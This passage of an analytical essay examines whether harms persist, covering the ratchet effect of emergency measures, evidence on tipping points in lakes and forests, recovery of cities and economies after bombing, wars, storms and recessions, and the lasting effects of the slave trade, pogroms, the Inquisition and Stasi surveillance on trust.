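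Good manuals, recordings, simulators and teachers in other countries can all keep a temporary loss of skill from becoming permanent. So can relearning, since people often regain a skill faster than they first acquired it. The Polish endoscopists became worse at finding growths without AI. To judge whether that decline will last, it would help to know how quickly unaided practice restores their performance and whether hospitals still train newcomers without AI.

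### Emergency measures that outlive the emergency

Governments often take on new powers and spending in a crisis. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that they rarely give all of them up. In his account, government grows quickly during a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. This pattern is known as the ratchet effect.

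One reason is that an emergency measure gives some people an interest in keeping it. Suppose a wartime subsidy costs each of a million taxpayers £5 a year and pays £10,000 a year to each of 500 firms. When the war ends, the firms have good reason to lobby for the subsidy, and few taxpayers will fight it to save £5. Staff at the agency that runs it would lose their jobs if it ended. Voters have also become used to it, and officials have learned that they can introduce such measures. The United States began withholding income tax from most wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and employers still withhold it.

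The survival of a measure does not show that the crisis caused it. Governments grew in the twentieth century for many reasons, including ageing populations and demand for health care, so a wartime measure might have been adopted even without the war. Some measures also prove useful, and keeping those does no harm.

Emergency measures do not always become permanent. Many NATO members let their defence budgets fall after the Cold War, although armies and arms makers are the kind of organised interest that would be expected to prevent such cuts. An emergency law is easier to end if it has an expiry date, because its supporters then have to win a new vote rather than just block a repeal. A measure is also easier to end if its cost is high and visible. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, note that a crisis can open the way to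 fundamental change in one place and "lock in" the existing system in another. The risk of a ratchet is therefore a reason to check who gains from a measure and how it ends.

### How common are thresholds in nature?

Ecologists have tested alternative stable states more thoroughly than any of the other mechanisms, and shallow lakes are the standard example. Even for these lakes, the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

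Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared nutrient levels with chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If lakes with the same nutrient levels could be either clear or green, the data should form two clusters, and averaging over several years should make the clusters easier to see. The researchers first confirmed on simulated lakes that their tests could detect whether both states were possible at the same nutrient level.

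The real lakes behaved like the simulated lakes without alternative stable states. They formed one cluster, and nutrients predicted algae better as the averaging period grew. In the 99 lakes with five years of data, nutrients explained about 71% of the variation in algae in a single year and 84% in the five-year averages. Much of what looked like flipping between states was probably ordinary year-to-year variation.

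Other broad searches have had similar results. Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water, which found that very few met the criteria for a true regime shift, and a large meta-analysis that rarely detected thresholds.

These studies do not rule out thresholds. If every lake has its own tipping point, pooling hundreds of them can blur the jumps into a smooth curve. Rocha and colleagues also point out that the theory concerns the nutrients entering a lake, while most data record the nutrients already in the water. This matters a great deal for the model of Carpenter and colleagues, in which the clear and green states have different amounts of phosphorus in the water. A lake could jump from one state to the other as more phosphorus entered it, and a plot of algae against phosphorus in the water would still show a smooth line. Davidson and colleagues' results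 therefore count heavily against the idea that lakes with the same nutrient concentration come in two types, but less heavily against Carpenter and colleagues' model.

Forests provide better evidence for alternative stable states. *Positive feedbacks and alternative stable states in forest leaf types* reports that northern temperate forests tend to be mostly evergreen or mostly deciduous, with fewer mixtures than the environment alone would explain. Trees surrounded by their own type had 14–17% higher survival rates and produced four to seven times as many new trees. This feedback could cause the split between the two forest types, but the study's evidence for hysteresis comes from simulations.

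The number of published examples is a poor guide to how common regime shifts are. Rocha and colleagues describe a database of more than 3,500 cases, but it includes only those for which somebody has proposed a clear feedback, and nobody has counted the systems that changed gradually. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* suggests that ecologists also disagree because they study different systems at different scales, and because some look for patterns in data while others start from models.

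It is difficult to prove strictly that a system has more than one stable state. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, explain that an experimenter would have to hold conditions constant, start the system from different points and show that it settles into different lasting states. To show hysteresis, the experimenter would also have to push the system from one state to another and back, and show that it returns by a different path. Such experiments are rarely possible on a lake and never on a society. In 1974 the ecologist John Sutherland called multiple stable points "an undeniable reality" after studying the animals that settle on underwater surfaces, but he was then unable to repeat his results.

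If alternative stable states are hard to confirm in lakes, which researchers can measure every week and compare by the hundred, analysts should be slow to claim that they exist in public trust or democracy. Gradual damage can still last a long time without a threshold, so analysts should not assume recovery just because they doubt that a threshold exists.

### Questions to ask before claiming hysteresis

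- What loop would keep the bad state going after the cause has gone? Paige and colleagues report a mathematical proof that, in a broad class of models, two stable states require a reinforcing loop. The loop can consist of two harms, as when algae shade out plants and plants hold back algae. Finding one is not enough, because it may be too weak, like the release of phosphorus in a lake with b above 0.65.
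- Has the cause really gone? A society that still uses a harmful technology is like a lake that still receives sewage. Its failure to recover is no evidence of hysteresis.
- Could the recovery just be slow? The analyst should find the part of the system that takes longest to renew, such as soil, a generation of teachers or a body of law, and compare the time since the shock with that.
- At what level of the cause did the damage begin, and at what level would it end? Hysteresis means that these differ. Most claims come with evidence only about the first.
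- Can anybody act on the damaged state directly? Retraining staff or repealing a law may work where removing the original cause does not. A harm that is irreversible by one route may be cheap to reverse by another.
- Who would pay for the return, and who would lose by it? If the people who benefit from the new state can block a change, the harm may last without any technical obstacle to recovery.
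- Irreversible for whom? Rocha and colleagues give the example of summer sea ice in the Arctic, which some climate scientists think would come back if the planet cooled. The species and ways of life that depend on it might not.
- What observation would show that the claim is wrong? A similar town, profession or country that removed the cause and recovered would be strong evidence against it, and the analyst should look for one before putting "permanent" in a risk register.

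## Do populations and economies recover from disasters?

Statisticians in many cities and countries kept counting people and output after wars, slumps, storms and epidemics, and their records show how often places return to their earlier path and how long that takes. The records offer little evidence on whether trust or democracy has a tipping point. Whether a place recovers depends on what an analyst measures. Bombed cities have usually regained their share of the national population within about twenty years, but countries have often stayed poorer after a war or a banking crisis than they would otherwise have been.

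### Cities after bombing

During the Second World War, Allied bombers destroyed almost half of all buildings in 66 Japanese cities, killed about 300,000 people and left 40% of the residents homeless. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein treated the bombing as a natural experiment because the damage varied widely between cities. About 80% of the 303 cities in their data escaped almost untouched.

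They compared each city's population growth from 1940 to 1947 with its growth from 1947 to 1960. If bombing changed cities for good, those that lost people in the war should have grown no faster than the others afterwards. If the damage was temporary, each percentage point of growth lost by 1947 should have come back as an extra point later. Wartime growth also reflected things other than bombs, so they used only the part they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings.

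The typical city had regained its former relative size by 1960. After adjustment for each city's prewar growth rate, the recovery was about three-quarters complete in 1960 and complete in 1965. Government rebuilding money made little difference. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960, it accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

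*The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) lists several studies of wartime destruction that found only temporary effects. One, by Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland, compared heavily and lightly bombed districts in Vietnam and found no lasting effect on poverty, consumption or population density by 2002.

One reason for the quick return in Japan is that most residents survived. In the cities with casualties, about 1% of the population died on average, so many of the people who arrived after the war were coming home. Hiroshima is a harder test because the city government estimates that 140,000 of its roughly 350,000 people had died by the end of 1945. The atomic bomb destroyed nearly every building within two kilometres of the centre but left many standing on the outskirts. Some outer districts gained survivors from the old centre, which became the emptiest part of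 the city.

Takeda and Yamagishi digitised records for individual city blocks and found that the centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years. Natural advantages such as altitude and access to water did not explain its return. They then built a model in which moving is difficult and a district becomes more pleasant and more productive as more people live and work there. They fitted the model to data from 1955 to 1975 because earlier records were too sparse. The model reproduced the return to the centre by 1950, but only when it included the benefits of density.

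The model also has a second solution, in which the centre stays empty. Moving back makes sense only if people expect the centre to recover, so either expectation can fulfil itself. Like the lake that can be either clear or green, the centre has two possible stable states, but here expectations help decide which one comes about. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that rebuilding plans, tram lines, property rights and the ruined castle may have persuaded people that the centre would recover. The evidence for this is indirect, since the outcome without recovery exists only in the model.

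Temporary shocks have sometimes moved economic activity permanently. Berlin had Germany's leading airport before the war. The country's division shifted the main hub to Frankfurt, and it stayed there after reunification, as Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf showed in 2011. Takeda and Yamagishi note that studies of shocks other than wartime destruction often find lasting effects. They suspect this is because people expect a city to return to normal after bombing but not after other kinds of shock. How long a shock lasts probably matters too. Germany was divided for about 40 years, which gave airlines and passengers time to build their habits and investments around Frankfurt.

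The studies of bombed cities measure where people live but not their living standards. If the war made all of Japan poorer, a city could regain its share of the population without its residents regaining their incomes. Newcomers also offset deaths in a population count, which makes the count reasonable for judging whether a city will survive but not for judging how much harm the bombing did.

### Countries after wars and depressions

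National figures show less complete recoveries. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) studied consumer spending in 24 countries, using annual data starting between 1890 and 1914. Its statistical model allowed disasters to unfold over several years and to have both temporary and permanent effects. On average, spending fell by about 30% over six years. About half of that fall then reversed, leaving spending roughly 15% below the path it would otherwise have followed.

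Most of the cost comes from the half of the fall that is permanent. At a 2% discount rate, and with consumption otherwise flat, a permanent loss of 15% costs 7.5 years' consumption, counted from the low point. If the other half of the fall fades with a half-life of five years, it costs slightly less than one year's consumption. If the whole fall had faded at that speed, the total would have been about 1.9 years' consumption instead of 8.4.

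Treating every disaster as permanent would also be a mistake. Nakamura and colleagues used their model to explain why shares earn more on average than safe government bills. Their theory is that investors want compensation for the risk of a disaster. With the same assumptions about investors, a model in which disasters strike instantly and never fade predicts an extra return ten times as large as theirs does.

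Most of the disasters in the data occurred during the two world wars and the Great Depression, but others include Chile's economic collapses in the 1970s and 1980s. Because such events are rare, Nakamura and colleagues had to assume that their frequency, size and persistence were the same in every country and period. The average recovery of one half may therefore include countries that recovered fully and others that hardly recovered.

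More recent wars have also left lasting losses. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), economists at the International Monetary Fund, compared countries where fighting broke out after 1945 with countries at peace. Output was about 3% lower at the start of a conflict and 7% lower after five years, and a loss remained after ten. Five years into a major war, the stock of buildings and equipment was about 4% smaller and employment 3% lower. In surveys of people aged 50 and over in 41 countries, those who had lived through more years of war had worse health and weaker cognitive abilities, harm that would have remained even if output had returned to its trend.

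Economic recovery after a civil war depends mainly on whether fighting resumes. It resumed within five years in about 40% of cases, and output then failed to recover. Where peace held, output regained only a modest part of the wartime loss. Workers returned sooner than investment did, probably because investors feared that renewed fighting would destroy what they built. Many civil wars are therefore recurring harms, which may explain much of the difference between them and the Japanese case, where the bombing ended in 1945 and did not resume.

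### Storms

Economists disagree more sharply about natural disasters. In 2014 Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina matched national incomes with a reconstruction of about 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008. After a storm, incomes fell below their earlier trend and did not recover within twenty years. A storm worse than 90% of the others left income per person 7.4% below that trend two decades later. Growth was slightly slower for about fifteen years, so hardly anybody would have noticed the loss in any one year.

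Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2013. They compared each country that suffered a large disaster with a weighted average of unaffected countries whose earlier growth had been similar. Only extremely large disasters reduced output, and that result came from two cases in which a political revolution followed. After they controlled for the revolutions, even the largest disasters had no significant effect on growth.

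The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hsiang and Jina measured the physical force of every storm, so they had thousands of events in which to detect a loss of about half a percentage point of growth a year. Cavallo and colleagues had only a small number of catastrophes, so other events in each country could easily have hidden a loss of that size. But an estimate of such a small effect can easily be slightly wrong, and the errors add up over fifteen years just as the losses do. Cyclones probably do some lasting damage to countries they hit hard, but the 7.4% figure is much less certain than its precision suggests.

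### Slumps

A recession destroys no buildings and kills few people, so economists long expected output to return to its trend afterwards. Milton Friedman compared the economy to a string stretched along the underside of a board. A recession plucks the string downwards, and the string springs back to the board no matter how hard it is plucked.

European unemployment, by contrast, rose in the crises of the 1970s and was still high in the 1980s, long after they ended. In 1986 Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers called this hysteresis. One of their explanations was that workers negotiated wages to suit themselves and the unemployed had no say, so wages stayed too high for firms to hire them back. Inflation also began to rise at a higher level of unemployment than before, which discouraged governments from stimulating the economy.

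European unemployment later fell a long way, so the effect was very persistent but not permanent. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023) review the research since then in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*. They think damage to workers is unlikely to lower total employment forever, because new generations replace the people whose careers suffered. The loss can still last a lifetime for those people.

Output has a worse record than unemployment. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, report the lasting losses that they had found in 190 countries:

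| Type of crisis | Lasting loss of output |
|---|---|
| Balance-of-payments crisis (a country runs short of foreign currency) | 5% |
| Banking crisis | 10% |
| Both at once | 15% |

After a crisis, growth typically returned to its old rate but did not speed up enough to recover the lost output, which is called a level effect. Cerra and Saxena used data from 1974 to 2012 and found lasting losses after every type of recession, including those that began abroad or came from small policy mistakes. They argue that this helps explain why many poor countries have not caught up with rich ones, because poor countries have deeper and more frequent recessions.

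Other researchers have found much the same with different methods. As Cerra and colleagues report, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff examined 100 banking crises and found that income per person took eight years on average just to regain its earlier level, not its earlier trend. Blanchard, Eugenio Cerutti and Summers looked at 122 recessions in 23 rich countries and found that about 70% left output below its previous trend. The United States seems to rebound more strongly than most countries, and much of the early research used American data, which may be one reason economists took recovery for granted. Economists have also argued for decades over whether statistical tests can distinguish a very slow recovery from none.

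Studies disagree about whether wars or financial crises do more lasting damage. Balima and colleagues found larger losses from wars. Cerra and Saxena's earlier study, which used data from 1960 to 2001, found a partial recovery after civil wars and none after financial crises. Balima and colleagues warn that estimates from different methods may not be comparable, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

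### How a slump could leave a scar

The review by Cerra and colleagues describes several ways in which a temporary fall in spending could reduce output for much longer:

- **Lost skills and contacts.** People who lose their jobs stop practising, and what they knew about their old firm becomes useless. Employers may also treat a gap in a career as a bad sign. Students who graduate in a slump suffer for years afterwards.
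- **Less investment.** Firms that cannot sell their products put off buying machines, so the recovery starts with less equipment.
- **Less research.** Spending on research and development tends to fall in recessions. After 2008, firms with weak finances cut back on innovation more than other firms did, and this accounted for about a third of the slowdown in productivity growth within firms.
- **Fewer new firms.** New businesses often bring new technology into use, and fewer of them start in a slump.

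Lost research is the most worrying of these for the long run. Laid-off workers eventually retire and younger ones replace them, but an economy that loses two years of research may stay two years behind if each invention builds on earlier ones.

A recession could also do some good by closing weak firms and by leaving companies with idle staff who could work on research. But research spending usually falls in recessions, which counts against the research benefit. Closing weak firms may help some industries, but this cannot be the main effect of a recession if output usually ends up below its old trend.

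Some of the damage may be reversible. Cerra and colleagues cite evidence that British booms in the late 1980s and the 1990s lowered the unemployment rate the country could sustain without rising inflation. They also report that countries which used government spending and lower interest rates to soften a slump tended to lose less output in later years. Other economists doubt that a boom can reverse all the damage from a recession, especially lost innovation.

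### Did the crises cause the losses?

Output can be below its old trend after a crisis for reasons other than the crisis. In the United States, productivity growth had begun to slow before the 2008 financial crisis, according to research by John Fernald and colleagues. If so, output would have fallen behind the old trend anyway, and the contingency of the loss, meaning the share due to the crisis, is low. Slow recoveries in employment can also have other causes. American employment recovered more slowly after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09 than after earlier ones, partly because of a slowdown in the growth of women's employment. Women's rapid entry into work had sped up the earlier recoveries, but it slowed as the gap with men's employment, which had been narrowing since the 1970s, closed.

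Cerra and colleagues reply that an American slowdown cannot explain why so many other rich countries also fell behind, or why the losses were larger where the financial crisis was worse. Evidence from within the United States supports them. Danny Yagan compared local areas that all faced the same national trends. For each extra percentage point that local unemployment rose in 2007–09, the share of working-age people with jobs later fell by more than 0.3 percentage points.

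The old trend may also have been too high. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2% a year and a credit boom raises that to 3% for five years. A crisis then takes output back to the path it would have followed without the boom. Five years later, an analyst who extends the 3% line will find output about 9% below trend, even though the crisis did no lasting harm.

Cerra and Saxena say that countries do not typically grow unusually fast before a crisis, which weakens this explanation as a general account. It may still fit particular cases, since other economists have found that recessions are deeper and recoveries slower after expansions with heavy borrowing. The opposite mistake is to take a lasting loss for a recovery. After 2008, official estimates of how much the American economy could produce came down until they met actual output, which closed the measured gap even though the lost output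 had not come back.

A harder objection is that crises and weak growth may share a cause. Corrupt or incompetent government, for example, could produce both a banking collapse and decades of poor growth, even if the collapse itself did nothing to slow growth. To test this, researchers need slumps that began for reasons unrelated to a country's own prospects.

Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor looked for such slumps in 125 years of data from 17 countries. A country that fixes its exchange rate to a foreign currency and lets money cross its borders freely has to follow the foreign country's interest rates. When the foreign central bank raises rates for domestic reasons, the follower's economy slows regardless of its own prospects. A rise of one percentage point reduced output by about 6% over 12 years in data since 1890, but only by about 2.5% in data since the Second World War. The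 method assumes that foreign rates affect the follower only through its own interest rates, which is doubtful when the two countries trade heavily.

Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers provide a second test. Governments sometimes cause recessions by deliberately slowing the economy to bring inflation down. Recessions like these, caused by a fall in demand, were almost as likely as others to leave a lasting gap. A shared cause can't easily explain this result.

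Together, these tests make it likely that some slumps do lasting harm, but they do not show that banking crises cause the whole 10% loss that follows them. Cerra and Saxena produced that figure and also co-wrote the review that defends the hysteresis reading, so an analyst should probably treat 10% as towards the upper end of the range.

### Output after COVID-19

The IMF's *Slow-Healing Scars* (2021) predicted that the pandemic would leave world output in 2024 about 3% below pre-pandemic forecasts. The IMF expected a smaller lasting loss than after the 2008 financial crisis, because banks had stayed sound, and it expected poorer countries to lose the most. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, pointed out that by late 2021 the IMF forecast losses for most countries, but not for the United States or the emerging economies of Eastern Europe.

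The World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026) compares income per person in 2025 with what it would have been if the 2010–19 trend had continued. Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, used IMF figures from April 2025 to make a similar comparison for total output, so its 2025 figures were forecasts.

| Economy | Output in 2025 against the pre-pandemic trend | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World | about 1% below, per person | World Bank |
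| Advanced economies | mostly back to trend, per person | World Bank |
| Emerging and developing economies | about 4% below, per person | World Bank |
| United States | 4 percentage points above | Voronoi |
| Euro area | 2.8 percentage points below | Voronoi |
| China | 7.4 percentage points below | Voronoi |

The forecasts therefore seem to have been too pessimistic about the world as a whole but right about which countries would struggle. This comparison is rough, because the IMF predicted total output relative to earlier forecasts, while the World Bank measured income per person relative to a trend line.

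The size of the initial fall in output was a poor guide to the later shortfall. World output per person fell by nearly 4% in 2020, during the pandemic, and by nearly 3% in 2009, during the financial crisis. Yet five years after the pandemic, the shortfall from trend was only about a sixth as large as it had been five years after the financial crisis.

Policy explains part of the difference. Rich countries spent far more, and for longer, after 2020 than after 2009. Many poorer countries entered the pandemic with large debts and could not do the same. In 2025, income per person was still below its 2019 level in about 10% of advanced economies, over 40% of low-income countries, and nearly 60% of those affected by conflict or weak government.

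Not all the gaps in the table are lasting damage from the pandemic. China's growth had been slowing for years before 2020, so extending its trend from the previous decade probably overstates what it would have produced without the pandemic. Voronoi attributes part of the euro area's shortfall to the energy shock after Russia invaded Ukraine. The figures could also miss slow damage, such as schooling lost in lockdowns, which would affect output only as those pupils start work.

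The pandemic's effect is getting harder to isolate. In October 2026 the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). War had pushed up energy prices, and the IMF warned that low-income countries remained vulnerable. If those countries fall further behind their old trend this year, both the new shock and the weak position the pandemic left them in will have contributed.

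### What recovery seems to require

The places that recovered best had kept most of what they needed to rebuild. Bombs destroyed buildings in Japanese cities, but most residents survived and still knew how to build houses and run factories. Even Hiroshima, which lost a far larger share of its people, could draw on the rest of Japan for workers and materials. If a disaster removed the people with a particular skill from every region at once, no other region could supply replacements.

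Places with working institutions also tend to recover better. Property rights may have helped to bring people back to the centre of Hiroshima. The only disasters with lasting effects in Cavallo and colleagues' study were the two followed by revolutions. The countries furthest behind after COVID-19 include many with weak governments or continuing conflict. Balima and colleagues find that recoveries from war were stronger where peace lasted, inflation was low and governments settled their debts early.

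The evidence on outside help is more mixed. Balima and colleagues find that aid is associated with better recoveries, but they describe their results on post-war policies as correlations, and donors may prefer to help countries that are already doing well. Japan's rebuilding subsidies had little effect on which cities grew. A country that has lost its tax system probably needs foreign money more than a city inside a functioning state does.

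All of this evidence comes from places that survived well enough to be studied. Nakamura and colleagues could include only countries with unbroken annual data from before the First World War. A state that collapsed and stopped collecting statistics would have dropped out, so their estimate that half of the fall reverses is probably too high for countries in general. Davis and Weinstein largely avoided this problem among cities, because they selected cities by their 1925 population, long before the bombing, but all of those cities were in one country, which survived.

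The direction of the bias is clearer than its size. Some countries are missing from the long records because they were poor or not yet independent, not because a disaster ruined them. Nobody knows how well they would have recovered. The larger gap in the evidence is that no disaster in these studies left every country unable to help the others. Even in the world wars, some countries kept their factories and farms working and could send food, money and machines to the rest.

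## Do beliefs, trust and learning recover?

Trust and knowledge are harder to measure than population or output, but surveys, votes and school tests give some idea of how they change. Economists have used such records to study whether old shocks still affect what people believe. These persistence studies usually compare places or groups that a shock hit hard with similar ones it hit lightly. They are the closest historical evidence on epistemic degradation, although most of that evidence concerns trust and prejudice rather than people's ability to reason or check claims.

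### The slave trade and trust in Africa

Between 1400 and 1900, traders shipped millions of people out of Africa as slaves. At first, most captives came from wars and large raids. Later, people also kidnapped and sold their own neighbours, partly because they could exchange captives for guns and so protect themselves. In the 1840s a German missionary asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Almost 20% had been sold by relatives or friends.

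In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) suspected that people living through the slave trade learned to distrust others and taught their children to do the same. They matched estimates of how many slaves came from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 countries. People from ethnic groups that had lost more members to the trade were less likely to trust their relatives, neighbours, other ethnic groups and local council.

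The effect was small. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies, and one standard deviation more exposure to the slave trade was associated with 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations less trust. By the study's figures, exposure explains only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours.

Groups that already distrusted each other might have sold more slaves, in which case the trade would not have caused the distrust. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast, where the buyers were. Groups that lived nearer the coast lost more people to the trade and have less trusting descendants. In Asia and Europe, which they used for comparison, distance from the coast had no clear relationship with trust.

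They also looked at people who had moved. If the slave trade lowers trust today because it ruined courts and local government, the history of the place where a person lives now should matter more. If parents pass distrust to their children, ancestry should matter more. Both mattered, but ancestry mattered at least twice as much.

Nunn and Wantchekon offer more than one explanation for why the distrust has lasted. A distrustful generation may build weak institutions, which make cheating easy and give the next generation good reason to be distrustful too. That would be a self-sustaining regime, like the green lake. Or the distrust may be fading slowly, since the trade lasted over 400 years and had ended only about a century before the survey. Their data cannot show whether the harm is permanent, as the first explanation implies, or transient with a long half-life, as the second does.

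### Anti-Semitism in German towns

When the plague reached Germany in 1348–50, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Almost 600 years later, after the First World War, violence against Jews rose again across the country. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth asked whether this later violence happened in the same places as the medieval murders.

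They found pogroms in the 1920s in 19 of the 232 towns that had attacked their Jewish residents during the plague, and in one of the 88 that had not. The rate was about seven times as high, but a single extra pogrom in the second group would have halved that ratio. Towns with a plague pogrom also gave the Nazi Party more of their vote in 1928 (4.0%, against 2.7% in the other towns), and more of them had synagogues damaged or destroyed in 1938 (94%, against 79%). Still, more than nine in ten of the towns with a plague pogrom had none in the 1920s, so a town's medieval history was far from determining what it did later.

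Voigtländer and Voth think parents passed the hatred on, and that it survived because so few outsiders arrived. Half the towns had fewer than about 9,000 inhabitants even in 1933, and marriages between towns were relatively rare. Festivals, plays and church sculptures kept old accusations in view. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a 1337 attack on its Jews every year until 1968. Where Jews were largely absent for centuries, residents also had little chance to learn from experience that the accusations were false.

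The link faded in some towns. In the cities of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance in northern Germany, whether a city had a plague pogrom was essentially unrelated to its anti-Semitism in the twentieth century. The link was also weaker in southern towns that were more open to trade, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750, mainly through immigration. The hatred may have weakened because newcomers had not grown up with the local traditions. However, geographical isolation made no measurable difference, which fits this explanation less well.

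Years without violence did not show that a town had recovered. Anti-Jewish riots broke out in several German towns in 1819, and Voigtländer and Voth record them in 6% of towns with a plague pogrom but only 1% of the others. An observer in 1800 could easily have thought the hatred was gone when it could still lead to violence in another crisis.

### Inquisitors and informers

The Spanish Inquisition (1478–1834) tried people for offences against Catholic doctrine. Cases began with a secret accusation, and most of the evidence came from relatives and acquaintances of the accused. In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) collected records of 67,521 trials and calculated, for each municipality, the share of years in which at least one resident faced trial.

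Output per person today is about €19,450 in Spanish municipalities with no recorded Inquisition trials and about €18,000 in the most heavily affected ones. People there also trust others less, according to surveys of more than 26,000 Spaniards described in The Conversation's *Extraordinarily, the effects of the Spanish Inquisition linger to this day*. The share of people with higher education is 5.6% lower in places with moderate persecution than in places with none.

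The Inquisition held few trials, about 380 a year in all of Spain, or roughly 16 per municipality over three and a half centuries. It worked mostly through fear, and it announced sentences at large public ceremonies. If this interpretation is right, a few well-known cases were enough to make people careful about what they said to each other.

Drelichman and colleagues calculate that Spain's output would be 4.1% higher today if the Inquisition had never existed. This figure is uncertain, partly because Spain does not publish full output figures for municipalities, so they estimated output from the brightness of lights at night. Tax return data gave a less precise result in the same direction, but cover only 36% of municipalities. The calculation also assumes that differences between towns can be added up into an effect on the whole country. If some towns gained businesses that avoided others,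 the national loss would be smaller.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, recruited informers until 1989. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2020) compared neighbouring areas on opposite sides of administrative borders, where spying differed but most other conditions should have been alike. They chose neighbours because the Stasi might have sent more informers to places that were already troubled. More spying led to less trust in other people and in institutions after reunification, as well as lower incomes and more unemployment. A 2016 version with the same title found that the economic effects continued through the 1990s and 2000s, and that more people moved away from heavily watched counties.

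In Africa, Spain and East Germany, much of the danger came from people the victims knew, so being suspicious of friends was a sensible precaution at the time. It became harmful when people kept the habit after the danger had passed, because suspicious people have fewer chances to discover that others are now trustworthy.

### How East Germans' views changed

East Germans are also a case of partial recovery, or at least of convergence. For more than 40 years they lived under a government that ran most of the economy, while West Germans lived in a market economy. *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) used surveys taken after reunification in 1990. The surveys asked, among other things, whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for people's financial security (NBER, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*).

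East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after adjustment for economic circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. But East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would close within one to two generations.

That estimate may be too optimistic. A gap remained 27 years after reunification, and it was closing more slowly than before. Even people born after 1990 differed somewhat, which suggests that parents had passed on their views. A forecast depends heavily on the shape of the decline. A gap that halves in 20 years will be gone after 40 if it keeps closing at the same pace, but a quarter of it will remain if it only halves again in the next 20.

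The East German case is useful only for judging how fast beliefs change, because supporting a larger role for the state is not a harm. Conditions were also unusually good for convergence, because East Germans took on West German laws and institutions almost immediately and could watch the same television and move west for work. A society that had to recover without a richer neighbour would probably take longer.

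### Could the patterns be chance?

The economist Morgan Kelly has argued that many persistence studies mistake coincidence for history, because neighbouring places resemble each other.

A country with 100 villages in four valleys shows the problem. Villages in the same valley have the same customs. In the Middle Ages, the villages in two of the valleys held markets. Today, for unrelated reasons, the villages in two of the valleys have choirs. There are six ways to pick two valleys out of four, so there is a one-in-six chance that the choirs are exactly where the markets were, and another one-in-six chance that they are exactly where the markets were not. A third of the time, medieval markets will seem to predict modern choirs perfectly. A researcher who treats the 100 villages as separate pieces of evidence, when there are really only four, will conclude that the pattern is very unlikely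 to be chance.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested the same idea on a computer. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value. The two were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values. Researchers usually accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A common version of that test, which ignores the similarity between neighbours, found a link in 38% of the simulations.

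*Understanding Persistence* (Kelly, 2020) found that simple checks for broad regional patterns typically cut the effects in 25 well-known studies by more than half, and that most of the best-known results no longer passed the 5% significance test. Conley and Kelly later applied a more thorough correction to 30 studies. Only two passed at the 5% level, and two more at the looser 10% level.

Three of the studies described above were among the 30. The table gives the corrected probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong.

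| Study | Probability |
|---|---|
| Spanish Inquisition and income | 3% |
| Plague pogroms and later anti-Semitism | 7% |
| Slave trade and trust | 58% |

The Inquisition result therefore holds up best. The slave trade result survived a simpler check for regional patterns but does badly on this one, so it depends on how a researcher allows for geography. Even the Inquisition result is less secure than the 3% figure implies, because one or two of 30 studies would pass the 5% test by luck if none of the effects existed.

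An effect can be real and still fail the test. For most studies, Conley and Kelly sorted places into four or five large regions, which leaves so little independent evidence that only a very clear effect can pass. They tested one main result from each paper and warn that the other results may be sounder. Voigtländer and Voth, for example, also compared towns only a few miles apart, which makes broad regional patterns less likely to explain the result.

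The full set of results also looks different from pure noise. If none of the 30 effects existed and nobody had selected the studies for their results, about half of the corrected probabilities should be above 50%, but only five are. This could be because many of the effects are real but too weak to measure precisely, or because journals chose studies with strong-looking results, and probably both are true.

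### What reviewers conclude

Sevilla's *Persistence* (2021) reviewed seven papers, including the studies of African trust and German anti-Semitism, and repeated their analyses. Sevilla found "moderate evidence" that events can affect people's descendants several generations later. On a rough average, one standard deviation more exposure to a historical event was associated with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. In the studies that tried to isolate cause and effect, the average was 0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation between people or places. Sevilla considers it an open question whether such effects usually fade, stay constant or grow.

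Some of the best evidence that parents shape their children's attitudes comes from the children of immigrants. If two people grow up in the same city but their attitudes differ in the same way as attitudes in their parents' home countries, the difference probably came through their families.

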